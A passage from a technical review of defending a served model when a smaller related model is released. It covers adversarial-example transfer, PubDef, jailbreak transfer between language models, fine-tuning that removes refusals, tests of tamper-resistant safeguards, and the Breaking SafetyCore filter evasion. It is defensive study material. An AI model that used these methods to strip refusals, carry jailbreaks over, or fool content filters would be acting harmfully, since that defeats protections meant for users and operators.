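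The best CIFAR-10 result exceeds both estimates. If the averages count each failed attack as 4,000 queries, as they appear to, then a fooling rate of 15% implies an average of at least 3,400, more than 200 times the number for an undefended copy. The weakest results were for the ImageNet models with a fooling rate of 97% and the two networks that became more useful to the attacker. The results vary too much for a single range to describe them well. Unpairing worked very well for close copies of a CIFAR-10 classifier, which were the most dangerous models to release, and unreliably elsewhere.

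The paper appeared at a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning in February 2023, and IEEE (2023) lists it in the proceedings under "Integrity at Inference". In a version of Hong's publication list from April 2024, the paper's entry links to the paper and a talk but includes no correction and, unlike many other entries, no link to code. Other researchers would need the code to find out quickly whether the odd rows are errors in the tables or real failures.

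### Applying the idea to language models

Hong and colleagues tested similarity-unpairing only on image classifiers, and the version that worked best doesn't transfer directly to text. A language model first converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding, and this list is usually shorter in a small model than in a large one. The two models' gradients with respect to their embeddings then contain different numbers of entries, so the cosine similarity between them is undefined.

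If both models use the same vocabulary, a developer could instead compare gradients with respect to the choice of token, which contain one number for every token in the vocabulary at each position in the prompt. Searches such as GCG use these gradients to propose token swaps, so making the two models' gradients less alike might weaken jailbreaks that an attacker builds from scratch on the released model and then uses on the server model. It would do less against published techniques such as wrapping a request in a story, which the attacker can try without calculating a gradient.

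Angell and colleagues found that jailbreaks transferred better after they trained a surrogate to imitate its target, which gives some reason to think that reducing similarity could help. But they only tested increasing it. Some of the dissimilar pairs in their study also showed strong transfer, so even if a developer made a released language model less like the server model, the same jailbreaks could still work on both.

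## Training either model to resist adversarial examples

Unpairing leaves both models as easy to fool as before and only makes one a poor guide to the other. Adversarial training, the standard defence against adversarial examples, makes a model harder to fool. The developer looks for weights θ that solve

minimise over θ: the average over images of [ max L(f(x + δ; θ), y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε ]

The maximum inside the brackets is the attacker's problem from earlier, with the change to the image written as δ. The minimum outside is ordinary training, except that the model learns from the altered images. Nobody can find the exact maximum for a large network, so the developer approximates it by running a short PGD attack on the current model at each training step. They then adjust the weights to lower the loss on the resulting images, keeping the correct labels. Each step needs a new attack because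 the weights have changed. With seven PGD steps, one update takes about eight gradient calculations, compared with one in ordinary training. Abdelnabi and Fritz (2021), in *What's in the box?!*, note that an early version took 80 hours on CIFAR-10, though later shortcuts cut this to minutes. The training still lowers accuracy on ordinary images.

A developer can train the server model, the released model, or both to resist adversarial examples. Hong and colleagues tried all three options on CIFAR-10, and the results differed more than one might expect.

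### A robust server model

Training the server model to resist adversarial examples, using seven-step PGD and the usual limit of 8/255, lowered its accuracy from 91.0% to 80.2%. Hong and colleagues then made small models from the trained server model and attacked it as before. The last column repeats the fooling rates for the undefended server model.

| Model the attacker holds | RFR (PGD), robust server | FR, robust server | FR, undefended server |
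|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 23% | 28% |
| Quantized copy | 1.00 | 64% | 100% |
| Pruned copy | 0.80 | 53% | 100% |
| Attacker's own new ResNet50 | 0.65 | 49% | 82% |
| MobileNetV2 trained from scratch | 0.61 | 47% | 87% |
| Distilled ResNet18 | 0.05 | 25% | 85% |

The quantized copy is still a perfect surrogate, with an RFR of 1.00, because rounding changes a robust model's gradients as little as any other model's. This is less alarming here because adversarial training has reduced the damage that white-box examples do. The query attack now fails on more than a third of images, even when it uses the quantized copy.

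Releasing that copy raises the fooling rate by 41 points, compared with 72 when the server model was undefended. Adversarial training makes the server model harder for everyone to fool, but an attacker who can already train a good surrogate gains almost as much from the release as before (15 points, compared with 18).

The attack also remains quick when it succeeds. It averaged 1,475 queries with the quantized copy, but if each failure counts as 4,000, failures account for about 1,440 of that average, so the successful attacks must have used very few.

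Hong and colleagues repeated part of the test with RobNet, an architecture that a search program had selected for robustness. Its accuracy was only 77%. The quantized copy again had an RFR of 1.00, and the pruned copy had an RFR of 0.84. Having either copy roughly doubled the query attacker's success rate, to between 45% and 55%.

The distilled ResNet18 in the last row was almost useless to the attacker, raising the fooling rate by only two points. It was also more accurate than its teacher (87.7% against 80.2%), which suggests that it learned mainly from the correct labels on unaltered images and did not acquire the teacher's robustness. MobileNetV2, NASNet and SqueezeNet went through adversarial training themselves, so in these cases both models are robust. All three were much better surrogates than the distilled network, with RFRs of 0.52 to 0.62 and fooling rates of 43% to 48%. A developer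 with a robust server model may therefore do better to release an ordinary small model than a robust one.

### A robust released model

A developer who won't accept a less accurate server model can instead train only the released model adversarially. Hong and colleagues trained five networks this way and used each to attack the undefended server model. PGD examples had an RFR between 0.22 (MobileNetV2) and 0.42 (NASNet). The query attack succeeded on 44% to 59% of images, compared with 28% for an attacker with no surrogate and 82% for one with their own ordinary ResNet50. Releasing any of these networks therefore does no harm if the attacker already has such a ResNet50.

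This protection makes the small model less accurate for its users. Hong and colleagues put the loss at 10 to 18 percentage points, but their tables show a loss of 8 to 10 points when each defended network is compared with an undefended one of the same design. The larger figure seems to include the accuracy gap between small networks and the server model. A phone app whose accuracy falls from 92% to 82% makes more than twice as many mistakes.

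They also tried robust distillation, a method from Goldblum and co-workers that trains a student to keep matching its teacher's answers when someone has altered the image. A ResNet18 trained this way had an RFR of 0.26 and a fooling rate of 44%, but was only 72% accurate. Plain adversarial training of the same network gave 0.30 and 47%, with 78% accuracy, so robust distillation lost too much accuracy for such small reductions in the other two measures.

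Similarity-unpairing keeps the small model accurate, but adversarial training usually gives the server more protection, judging by Hong and colleagues' figures. When they quantized and unpaired a copy for release, the query attack succeeded on 74% of images, well above the rate for every robust network they tested. They conclude that unpairing protects the server better than any robust model, but they base this on a comparison with an unpaired copy that is still the size of the server model.

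### Matching the surrogate to the target

In both arrangements, the attacker did worst when one model was robust and the other was not. Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026) found the same pattern on a much larger scale in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*. They ran nine transfer attacks against publicly available classifiers, using 181 models in all. "Defended" models came from RobustBench, a public collection of networks built to resist adversarial examples. The table shows how many points of accuracy the targets lost, averaged over the nine attacks. The defended surrogate is the one with middling robustness.

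| Dataset | Surrogate | Loss on undefended targets | Loss on defended targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Undefended | 71.4 | 2.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | Defended | 20.9 | 9.0 |
| ImageNet | Undefended | 33.2 | 1.7 |
| ImageNet | Defended | 8.2 | 4.2 |

Against an undefended target, an undefended surrogate works better than a defended one, and the reverse is true for a defended target. A plausible reason is that ordinary networks rely partly on faint patterns that a small change can reverse. Adversarial training removes this reliance, so the network's gradient no longer points towards those patterns, and attacks that exploit them have little effect on it.

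Fenaux and colleagues used ten defended CIFAR-10 models, from the weakest to the strongest, as surrogates. They found no consistent relation between a surrogate's robustness and how well its adversarial examples transferred, so an attacker only needs to know which type of model to use.

Most earlier tests of transfer attacks used only undefended surrogates, which made defended models look safer than they are. The best attack from an undefended surrogate lowered the accuracy of defended CIFAR-10 models by 4.6 points, compared with 17.2 points for the best attack from a defended surrogate.

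### What the attacker gains from knowing

Fenaux and colleagues used these measurements to build a game that shows what a developer loses by revealing whether its model is defended. The developer picks a defended or an undefended target, the attacker picks a defended or an undefended surrogate, and the attacker's payoff is the target's error rate. The payoffs for one attack on ImageNet, VNI-FGSM, are as follows.

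| | Undefended target | Defended target |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended surrogate | 58.16% | 30.01% |
| Defended surrogate | 34.84% | 36.41% |

A developer who openly uses a defended target will face a defended surrogate and an error rate of 36.41%. If the attacker can't see the choice, the developer can do slightly better by mixing. Suppose they use the undefended target with probability q. The two surrogates are equally good for the attacker when

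58.16q + 30.01(1 − q) = 34.84q + 36.41(1 − q)

which gives a q of about 0.215. The error rate is then 36.07% whatever the attacker does, so openness costs the developer 0.34 points.

Openness reduced robustness in 11 of the 18 combinations of attack and dataset, by 0.02 to 1.04 points. If the attacker can also choose the best of the nine attacks, the reduction is zero on CIFAR-10 and 0.18 points on ImageNet. This effect is tiny compared with that of releasing a quantized copy, though Fenaux and colleagues argue that it is significant because the attacker learns only one fact.

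The disadvantage comes from having to make one fixed choice. In a zero-sum game like this, a player can announce the odds of the best mixture without losing anything, because the mixture already limits what the opponent's best reply can achieve. A developer who sent 21.5% of requests to the undefended model could publish that number and would need to hide only which model was about to handle each request.

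The game also assumes that the attacker reasons well without knowing how the target was trained. An attacker who carelessly assumes the target is undefended gains more from finding out. For the same attack on CIFAR-10, switching from an undefended to a defended surrogate raises a defended target's error rate from 15.7% to 29.5%, so keeping the training secret from such an attacker lowers the error rate by about 14 percentage points.

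A released model can easily reveal whether the server model was trained to resist adversarial examples. Anyone who holds a quantized or pruned copy can run PGD on it and see whether it resists, and the server model will have had the same training. The copy is also the right type of surrogate, so the attacker doesn't have to find one. An ordinary ResNet18 distilled from a robust server model gives the false impression that the server model isn't robust, and an attacker who trusted it would choose a poor surrogate. But this protects the server model only if the attacker doesn't think of an alternative, such as adversarially training their own ResNet50, which would raise their fooling rate from 25% to 49%.

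### Training the server model against known surrogates

Adversarial training prepares a model for any change within the limit, including changes that an attacker could find only with the model's own weights. Some of that effort is wasted if outsiders never see the weights. In *PUBDEF*, Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues (2023) propose training the server model only against attacks prepared on public models. They assume the attacker can download any public model for the same task, but can't train a new one or send the many queries that a query attack needs.

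An attack is then a choice from a finite list: a public model to use as the surrogate and an algorithm to run on it. Sitawarin and colleagues first considered a developer who trains a separate model against each attack and picks one at random to handle each input. With four surrogates and PGD as the only algorithm, the best mixture had an accuracy of 73.0% when the attacker also chose optimally. A single model trained against all four attacks at once did far better, with accuracies of 90.4% to 96.3%. PubDef, the resulting method, therefore trains one model to minimise

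average over images of [ L(f(x), y) + Σ πᵢ · L(f(xᵢ), y) ]

Here xᵢ is the image after attack i, and πᵢ is the weight given to that attack. The first term preserves accuracy on ordinary images. The simplest version, which draws one attack at random at each step, worked about as well as more elaborate ones.

PubDef's formula resembles that of adversarial training, but the altered images come from other people's models. Because these images don't depend on the weights the developer is training, the developer can prepare them once and reuse them. Sitawarin and colleagues estimate that PubDef takes about half as long as adversarial training for 50 passes through the data.

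### Choosing the surrogates

Training against every public model would take a lot of computation and turned out to be unnecessary, because the way the surrogates had been trained mattered most. Sitawarin and colleagues sorted them into four groups: ordinary models, models trained against corruption such as noise and blur, models adversarially trained with a limit on the change to each colour value, and models adversarially trained with a limit on the overall size of the change. They used one model from each group for CIFAR-10. For ImageNet they used three models, because they could not find public ones trained with the overall limit.

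Leaving out a group could greatly lower accuracy under attack. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under the strongest attack fell from 88.6% to 56.9% without the corruption-trained model and to 60.1% without the one trained under the overall limit. Leaving out the ordinary model lowered it by only 5.2 points. Increasing the number of surrogates from four to as many as 24 raised accuracy under attack by about one point and lowered accuracy on ordinary images by about the same amount.

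### PubDef's results

The test paired each of 24 public models with each of 11 attack algorithms, making 264 attacks. The figures below are for the most effective attack against each defence.

| Server model | CIFAR-10, no attack | CIFAR-10, strongest attack | ImageNet, no attack | ImageNet, strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 96.3% | 0.0% | 80.4% | 0.0% |
| Best adversarially trained model | 85.3% | 68.8% | 63.0% | 36.2% |
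| PubDef | 96.1% | 88.6% | 78.5% | 62.3% |

PubDef is at least 20 points more accurate than adversarial training under attack and loses at most two points on ordinary images. Nearly all of the 264 attacks in the test were absent from its training, which included only PGD on three or four surrogates. Its accuracy against these unseen attacks was 1.7 points lower on CIFAR-10, and about 8 points lower on ImageNet, than against the attacks it was trained on.

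These results slightly favor the defense for two reasons. When choosing the ImageNet surrogates, Sitawarin and colleagues checked attacks from all the public models and replaced one surrogate as a result, so the remaining models weren't completely unseen. The attacker also has to use the same attack on every image. An attacker who submitted three or four versions of each image, made in different ways, would presumably succeed more often.

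Sitawarin and colleagues compared PubDef with a defence that resembles unpairing, except that it trains the server model and leaves the public models fixed. They trained a CIFAR-10 model with a penalty on the similarity between its gradients and those of the public models. Under the strongest attack, its accuracy was 49.9%, compared with 88.6% for PubDef, and its accuracy on ordinary images was also ten points lower. They suggest that changing gradient directions is an indirect way to stop attacks that a developer could put straight into the training data.

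### Whether PubDef covers a developer's own release

Sitawarin and colleagues used 24 surrogate models for each dataset, and they don't describe any as derived from the model that PubDef was defending. Nearly all the surrogates came from public collections, and they trained the few others to fill gaps in those collections. PubDef is therefore untested in the main case here, where the attack starts from a developer's own compressed model.

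PubDef is likely to fail if the released model is a close copy of the defended one. A PGD attack using the defended model's own weights reduced its accuracy to 0%, and an attack made on a quantized copy should do nearly as much damage. Sitawarin and colleagues recommend PubDef only where the developer can keep the weights secret. Even among unrelated models, the most damaging ImageNet surrogate was a ResNet-50, the same architecture as the model under attack.

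The developer could add the released model to the list of surrogates, but this is circular if the released model is made from the server model. Training the server model against the copy changes the server model, so the developer has to make a new copy, which is again a close match. The developer could avoid this by making the small model first, either by training a compact network from scratch or by distilling one from last year's server model, and then training the new server model against it. No result in the paper shows how well this would work, and it requires changing how the server model is trained, which Hong and colleagues ruled out.

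PubDef is also vulnerable to query attacks. The Square attack, using 1,000 queries per image and no surrogate, reduced PubDef's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 8.8%, while the adversarially trained model kept 67.3%. Adding random noise on the server brought PubDef's accuracy back up to 79.8%. An attacker who used the released model as a transfer prior would need fewer queries than Square does, but the study did not test this.

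### Several models that fail in different ways

An older line of work accepts that attackers will break some model and tries to stop the damage spreading. Abdelnabi and Fritz trained three to eight CIFAR-10 classifiers together so that an attack on one would not work on the rest. Each would then go to a different place, and an attacker who obtained one would learn little about the others. For every pair of models i and j, the training loss includes

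max( Lᵢ(x + ε · ∇Lⱼ) − Lᵢ(x), 0 )

This term measures how much a step along model j's gradient raises model i's loss, and it is zero if the step doesn't raise the loss. A second version replaces the gradient with a smooth approximation of its sign, to cover attacks such as FGSM. A penalty on the cosine between gradients, as in unpairing, was less helpful on its own once there were more than two models.

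Unlike the plain cosine penalty, the term stops falling once model j's gradient is harmless to model i, so training can't lower it further by pushing the two gradients into opposite directions, where a query attacker could use them again. A developer could apply the term to one released model and a fixed server model, but Abdelnabi and Fritz trained all their models jointly and at the same size.

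They report much less transfer than with an earlier method for making models diverse. They also report higher average accuracy under attack than with a set of adversarially trained models, and no loss of accuracy on ordinary images. However, their attacker had no training data, so it could not build a surrogate from scratch. *Mitigating Adversarial Attacks by Distributing Different Copies to Different Users* (2021) explores the related idea of giving each customer a different copy.

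In *EI-MTD*, Qian, Shao and colleagues (2020) combined diversity with robust distillation for networks of small devices such as cameras. They adversarially trained a large ResNet-101 in a data centre and distilled it into six compact student models, penalising the highest cosine similarity between any two students' gradients. When a device receives an image, a controller randomly picks one of the six students to classify it, using probabilities calculated by treating the choice as a game against the attacker.

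The students inherited much of the teacher's robustness. On PGD examples they were about 33 points more accurate than the same networks after normal training. Qian and colleagues trained them only on the teacher's scores. The ResNet18 in the earlier test, which seemed to inherit no robustness, also learned from the correct labels, and this may explain the difference. If so, a developer with a robust server model could influence how well a student works as a surrogate by choosing what the student learns from.

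Their measurements also show how much choosing a student at random helps. An attacker with a ShuffleNet surrogate reduced the larger ShuffleNet student to 18.6% accuracy, but left the MobileNet students above 50%. If the service always used the same student, the best one would have 31.1% accuracy against the attacker's best surrogate. Picking among the six with equal odds raises this to 39.6%, a figure calculated from the published table. That gain of more than eight points is much larger than the fractions of a point in the game between defended and undefended models, where one of the only two options was nearly always better. This is consistent with Fenaux and colleagues' suggestion that mixing several different defences could help more than mixing a defended model with an undefended one.

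A company with one large server model would have to build and run several to use this kind of mixing. Qian and colleagues could use six because theirs were small enough to run on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer. Their ResNet-101 only taught the students and never answered users' requests, so they had no reason to test whether a student could help an attacker fool it.

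## Safety training of released language models

Developers train the language models on their servers to refuse harmful requests, and they must decide whether to train a released model the same way. The choice affects two separate risks. People could misuse the released model itself, for example by asking it to help them make a weapon, or they could practise on it to find jailbreaks for the server model. Most research on the safety of open models concerns the first risk, and its results are of little use for judging the second.

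Removing a released model's refusals can raise one of the two risks and lower the other. The attacker can then use the model directly for harmful tasks, but can no longer test jailbreaks on it, because it answers harmful requests with or without a jailbreak.

### Training refusals and removing them

A language model learns most of what it knows in pretraining, when it predicts the next token in trillions of tokens of text. Safety training comes later. In its simplest form, the developer collects harmful requests, writes a refusal for each and adjusts the weights to minimise

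loss = −Σ log p(tokenₜ | request, earlier tokens of the refusal)

The loss for training on a refusal is the same cross-entropy loss as for image classifiers, summed over the tokens of the refusal, where p is the probability that the model gives each token. In preference optimisation, the model learns from comparisons or scores that favour a refusal over an answer that complies. OpenAI trained its gpt-oss models with deliberative alignment, which teaches a model to reason about the company's safety policies before it answers.

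Someone who holds the weights can run the same kind of training with compliant answers in place of the refusals, so that minimising the loss makes compliance more likely. They don't have to teach the model any chemistry or programming, because refusal training mostly changes which requests a model answers and leaves its knowledge in place. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI confirmed this on gpt-oss-120b in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They added a stage of reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for complying. Its refusal rate on unsafe prompts fell to nearly 0%, and it did as well as before on benchmarks such as GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

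### What a developer gives up by releasing weights

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can supplement refusals by filtering requests and answers, watching for misuse, banning customers and withdrawing a faulty model, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), a survey in Transactions on Machine Learning Research. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI reversed an update to GPT-4o after outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI can't withdraw the copies of gpt-oss-120b that people have downloaded, and they were downloading it more than 3 million times a month when the survey appeared. A developer can publish filters along with the weights, but users can switch them off.

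These differences make misuse of the released model harder to control, but they don't weaken the filters and monitoring on the server, which still apply to any jailbreak an attacker brings there.

### OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss

Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported testing it under harmful fine-tuning before release. Wallace and colleagues simulated an attacker who couldn't build such a model from scratch but had technical expertise, suitable data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. They trained one version of gpt-oss-120b for biology and another for cybersecurity, using OpenAI's own training software.

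OpenAI classes a model's biological capability as High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that neither version reached High in its field. Wallace and colleagues also compared the results with o3, a served model that OpenAI had already judged to be below High. The fine-tuned versions did worse than o3 overall on the internal tests. The biology version scored one point higher than o3 on a test of practical laboratory knowledge, and averaged about the same as o3 on four tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit. The cybersecurity version scored below o3 on professional hacking puzzles, and no model completed any of five simulated network intrusions without help.

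The model card shows o3 ahead on the laboratory-knowledge test as well. The difference may be because Wallace and colleagues tested a nearly finished version of gpt-oss, while the card covers the released one.

Testing only the released model would have missed some of this capability. On long written questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version scored above OpenAI's estimate for human experts. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to the removal of refusals and to web browsing.

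OpenAI's researchers didn't fine-tune other companies' open models for harm, so they probably underestimated what an attacker could already do with them. This strengthens their conclusion that gpt-oss added little to the biological risk. But they warn that a series of releases could reach a dangerous level of capability even if each one improves only slightly on the last.

All of these tests concern misuse. Neither the model card nor the paper discusses whether gpt-oss could help someone attack OpenAI's served models. According to the card, OpenAI trained gpt-oss to reason using reinforcement learning similar to o3's, and this gave the models a personality like ChatGPT's. The card also describes the gpt-oss vocabulary as an extension of the one that GPT-4o and o4-mini use. A string of tokens that an attacker found by searching on gpt-oss would therefore probably split into the same tokens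 on those models.

The card also reports how often the models withstood known jailbreaks. Depending on the type of request, gpt-oss-120b avoided unsafe answers 97.9% to 99.3% of the time and o4-mini 97.4% to 99.1%. Models with similar rates may fail on the same prompts or on different ones. If each model fails on 2% of prompts and the failures are unrelated, a prompt that works on gpt-oss-120b has a 2% chance of working on o4-mini, but it is certain to work if both models fail on the same prompts. If OpenAI gave both models the same prompts, it could measure the overlap by counting the shared failures in its existing results.

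### Safeguards meant to survive fine-tuning

Researchers have tried to build protections that an attacker can't train away. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026; first circulated in May 2026 as *One Step to the Side*) examines fifteen such defences. Some aim to stop the model from learning harmful behaviour. Others let it learn but aim to make it lose its general abilities in the process, leaving the attacker with a useless model.

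Several defences resemble adversarial training, except that the developer alters the model's weights or activations instead of its input:

minimise over θ: max L(θ + δ), with δ limited in size

Here θ is the weights, δ is the alteration, and L is a loss that is low when the model refuses harmful requests and answers ordinary ones. The model learns to keep refusing when someone alters it slightly. A defence called Vaccine alters the activations, and another called VAA alters the weights and concentrates on the examples the model handles worst.

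RepNoise attacks the information that harmful fine-tuning would use. It trains the model's activations on harmful answers to look like random noise.

A developer can also simulate the attack during training:

minimise over θ: L(θ) + λ · R(θ′), where θ′ is the model after a simulated attack

R is a penalty on the outcome of the attack, and λ is its weight. Booster penalises how far one simulated step moves the model towards harmful answers. CTRAP uses the same scheme to make the model break under attack, so that after the simulated step it responds to ordinary conversation with a fixed error token.

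SEAM and SDD aim to make a model less useful if someone trains it to be harmful, and neither method simulates an attack. SEAM trains the model so that the gradients for harmful answers and ordinary tasks point in opposite directions. A training step that makes the model better at harmful answers should then make it worse at ordinary tasks. SDD teaches the model to respond to harmful requests with fluent but irrelevant text, in the hope that undoing this habit will damage its ability to follow instructions.

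Zloczower and colleagues argue that all fifteen defences share a weakness, which is that each prepares for only a limited attack. Booster, for instance, makes the first step of harmful training unproductive, but after several hundred steps the weights have changed, and Booster doesn't ensure that further steps will also be unproductive. The developer applies the defence once, before release, after which the attacker can choose how long to train.

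### What happened when the attacker kept training

To test this, Zloczower and colleagues applied six of the defences to four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each defended model on the same harmful examples for three passes, at three different learning rates, for a total of 72 runs. A separate model scored each answer from 0 to 1 by how useful it was for the harmful request.

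In all 72 runs, the model was more harmful at the end than at release, by 0.372 on average. With Llama-3.1-8B at the highest learning rate, the six defended models finished with harmfulness scores between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended one finished at 0.528. When Vaccine was used on Llama-2-7B, the model's harmfulness rose from 0.013 to 0.393 and its score on general tasks from 0.451 to 0.537, so the attacker ended up with a more capable model than the one released.

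VAA was the exception on one model, Zephyr-7B, where harmfulness never exceeded 0.069. However, the defence lowered Zephyr's general score from 0.664 to 0.425 before any attack. VAA also made the attack on Qwen3-8B somewhat less effective. At the highest learning rate, harmfulness ended at 0.241 and the general score fell from 0.455 to 0.255, which is close to guessing among four options.

Zloczower and colleagues say most of the defences delayed the attack, but the delay was often slight. In most runs, harmfulness rose during the first pass through the data, over the same stretch of training as in the undefended model. They ran each combination only once and used a single set of harmful examples. They also didn't test RepNoise or any other defence that removes information, although they cite earlier research in which changing details such as the random seed overturned RepNoise's original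 results.

The survey by Casper and colleagues draws a similar conclusion from other studies. Developers of these defences often report resistance to thousands of harmful examples, but in outside tests the best ones lasted only several hundred training steps.

Removing dangerous material from the pretraining data has worked better in some cases, because the model never learns what the attacker wants to recover. Casper and colleagues cite models that resisted thousands of training steps, though they note that such an attack might still take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. A model without the knowledge can still use a textbook that someone pastes into the prompt. For gpt-oss, OpenAI filtered out some hazardous text and roughly halved several sets of biology data, but Wallace and colleagues found no clear effect on biology scores. The remaining data may have been enough for the model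 to learn from.

Someone practising jailbreaks on a released model has no reason to change its weights, so resistance to fine-tuning doesn't stop them. Filtering the training data probably wouldn't stop them either, because they only need to see whether the model refuses or complies, even if its answer is wrong.

### Whether the released model should refuse

The argument for releasing a model without refusal training is that attackers then can't use it to practice getting past refusals. A gradient-based search such as GCG looks for text that makes a model more likely to begin its response by complying. A model that never refuses already tends to begin that way, so the search would find almost nothing to improve and would reveal nothing about how to get past refusals. Trying published jailbreak techniques on the model would be just as uninformative.

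Anyone who downloads a capable model that doesn't refuse harmful requests can misuse it immediately. Distillation adds to this risk, because a student model can learn its teacher's knowledge without its refusals. *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs* (2025) reports an experiment that trained students on a medical model's answers, with no safety examples. Larger training sets made the students imitate the teacher more closely and give more unsafe answers.

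Refusal training mainly affects people who use a model as its developer released it, who are probably the large majority. It provides less protection against people who look for a model without safeguards. According to Casper and colleagues, thousands of open language models with their safeguards deliberately trained away are already available, so even an unskilled person can find one.

Leaving refusals out of a released model's training is just as reversible, because an attacker can train the model to refuse and then practise on it. The attacker's version might refuse in different circumstances from the server model, which would make the practice less realistic. But how well jailbreaks transfer may not depend only on refusals. Angell and colleagues improved transfer by training surrogates on only their targets' answers to harmless requests. Tan and colleagues hypothesise that a pretrained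 model's internal representations determine which jailbreaks carry over to models fine-tuned from it, and a model has those representations whether or not it has learned to refuse.

A developer who releases a model without refusals gives up protection against ordinary misuse. The model becomes less realistic for practising attacks on the server model, but a skilled attacker can remove that obstacle. An unskilled attacker can practise on another company's model, as Shukla and colleagues found when Llama proved a good guide to Gemma. Leaving out refusals looks more reasonable if the released model is too weak to be dangerous and the server model's refusals have gaps that other companies' models don't share. A developer could also use separate data to train each model to refuse, which might make the released one less realistic for practice without making it comply with harmful requests. Whether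 that works depends on how much the similarity of two models' safety training affects the transfer of attacks between them.

### Experiments on safety training and transfer

To measure that effect, researchers could train three versions of one small model, one with the server model's refusal training, one with different refusal training and one with none. They would then develop jailbreaks on each version and try them all on the server model. A non-exhaustive search found no such experiments.

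*Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (Meade, Patel and Reddy, 2024) compares how well different kinds of refusal training withstand attack. It tests adversarial strings found with GCG on 13 open models, six trained to refuse through preference optimisation and seven through supervised fine-tuning alone. Strings prepared on models with only supervised fine-tuning sometimes worked on other models trained the same way. On three of the preference-trained models, they produced no average increase in harmful answers.

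Strings prepared on preference-trained models didn't transfer reliably either, even between the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama-2-Chat. A difference in safety training may therefore not explain the poor transfer, although Fenaux and colleagues found that attacking defended image classifiers takes a surrogate with the same kind of defence as the target. The search often failed even on the model it was run on. On the larger Llama, its strings raised the rate of harmful answers by only 4 percentage points on average. Tan and colleagues' newer method did far better than GCG on fine-tuned descendants of the same model, so poor transfer may reflect a weak search.

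In an experiment relevant to distillation, Meade and colleagues also fine-tuned the base version of Llama-2-7B on conversations that included answers from Llama-2-7B-Chat. With no attack, the resulting student gave harmful answers to 0.2% of requests, and Llama-2-7B-Chat gave none. Yet as a group, models that learned to refuse through fine-tuning were much easier to jailbreak than the preference-trained ones. A small model can therefore refuse about as often as its teacher on ordinary tests and still be much easier to jailbreak, in which case many of the jailbreaks that work on it may fail on the teacher.

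*CCJA* (2025), which presents another jailbreak method, reports that prompts transferred better from strongly safety-trained surrogates than from weakly trained ones. Prompts prepared on Llama-2 and Llama-3 lost at most 5% of their success rate on Mistral and Vicuna, which have weaker safety training. Prompts moved from weaker models to stronger ones typically lost about 20%. The targets also differed, so the gap could simply mean that Mistral and Vicuna are easier to jailbreak. The models also come from several developers and differ in much more than their safety training.

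## Hiding the released weights and guarding the server

Unpairing, adversarial training and safety training all change one of the two models. A developer can also leave both unchanged and make them harder to reach. It can protect the released weights from extraction on the device. It can also limit queries to the server, watch for attacks, and screen the server model's inputs and outputs. Hiding the weights is possible only for a model that ships inside an app or a phone's software, not for one that anyone can download, such as Muse Glimmer.

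### Hiding a model on the device

The simplest protection is encryption, where the app stores the model as a scrambled file and decrypts it before use. Obfuscation leaves the model usable but hard to read, for example by converting it into program code or stripping the descriptive text from the file. A developer can also run the model in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of the processor whose memory the rest of the phone can't read.

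Many developers do none of this. Nayan, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, reviewed research on extracting models from devices and tested some of the methods. They collected about 210,000 Android apps from 2020 onwards and found 16,500 models in them, about 3,000 of them unique. An automated tool recovered 48.81% of all the models in readable form, but only 33.83% of the unique ones, so models that many apps share were less often protected. A company's own filter is less likely to be shared across apps, so the lower figure is probably the better estimate of how likely it is to be recovered.

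Encrypting a model adds very little delay. Decrypting a one-megabyte model took 0.02 seconds on a Pixel 6 phone. Encryption stops people from extracting models by automatically unpacking thousands of apps, but the phone has to decrypt the model to run it, and someone who controls the phone can then look for it in memory. Some developers have also shipped the decryption key inside the app.

Extracting models from memory proved harder than earlier research suggested. Nayan and colleagues tried it on ten encrypted models and recovered no complete, usable model, although their tool had previously recovered one protected by three layers of encryption. Some apps blocked the tool. Others would not run the model without a local bank account or a phone number from a particular country. The tool also had trouble finding where a model began and ended in memory. Several of these obstacles are serious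 only for researchers working through many apps. An attacker interested in one company's filter could open the required bank account, so the ten failures are weak evidence that encryption would stop such an attacker.

Trusted execution environments keep the weights out of ordinary memory, but they have little memory and run models slowly. ShadowNet works around this by keeping only some layers inside the environment and running the rest on the graphics chip with disguised weights. Nayan and colleagues reproduced its published results on three standard networks. The setup took so much manual work that they doubt many developers would adopt it, and they could not test it on the models from their app collection.

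Even if the weights are perfectly hidden, an attacker can still query the model, and Huckelberry and colleagues trained a useful substitute from a model's labels alone. Nayan and colleagues suggest that a defender might detect such querying from its power consumption, but that is unlikely on a phone the attacker owns. Protecting the weights therefore makes the released model less useful as a surrogate, but the attacker can still use it as one.

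### SafetyCore

Google did not encrypt the image filter in SafetyCore, an Android service introduced in November 2024. The service checks pictures for nudity on the phone so that they stay private. Google Messages uses it to blur explicit pictures and show a warning.

In *Breaking SafetyCore*, Guyomard, Mauvisseau and Paindavoine (2025) report that they found the model among the service's files, made a version that supports gradients and attacked it with PGD. They altered three harmless pictures and sent them to an Android phone, where Google Messages blurred all three. They say the same method lets explicit pictures through unblurred, but for ethical reasons they did not show this. The original model used 8-bit integers, and they saw no significant difference between it and their full-precision version. Rounding and a file format without gradients may explain the weak result in the AutoML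 test, but they did not protect SafetyCore.

All Android phones use the same SafetyCore model, so a picture that fools it on one phone should fool it on the others. Guyomard and colleagues carried out the on-device half of the scenario that Hong and colleagues had imagined for Google. They did not test any server model, because SafetyCore runs only on the device, so it is unknown whether their pictures would fool any classifier on Google's servers.

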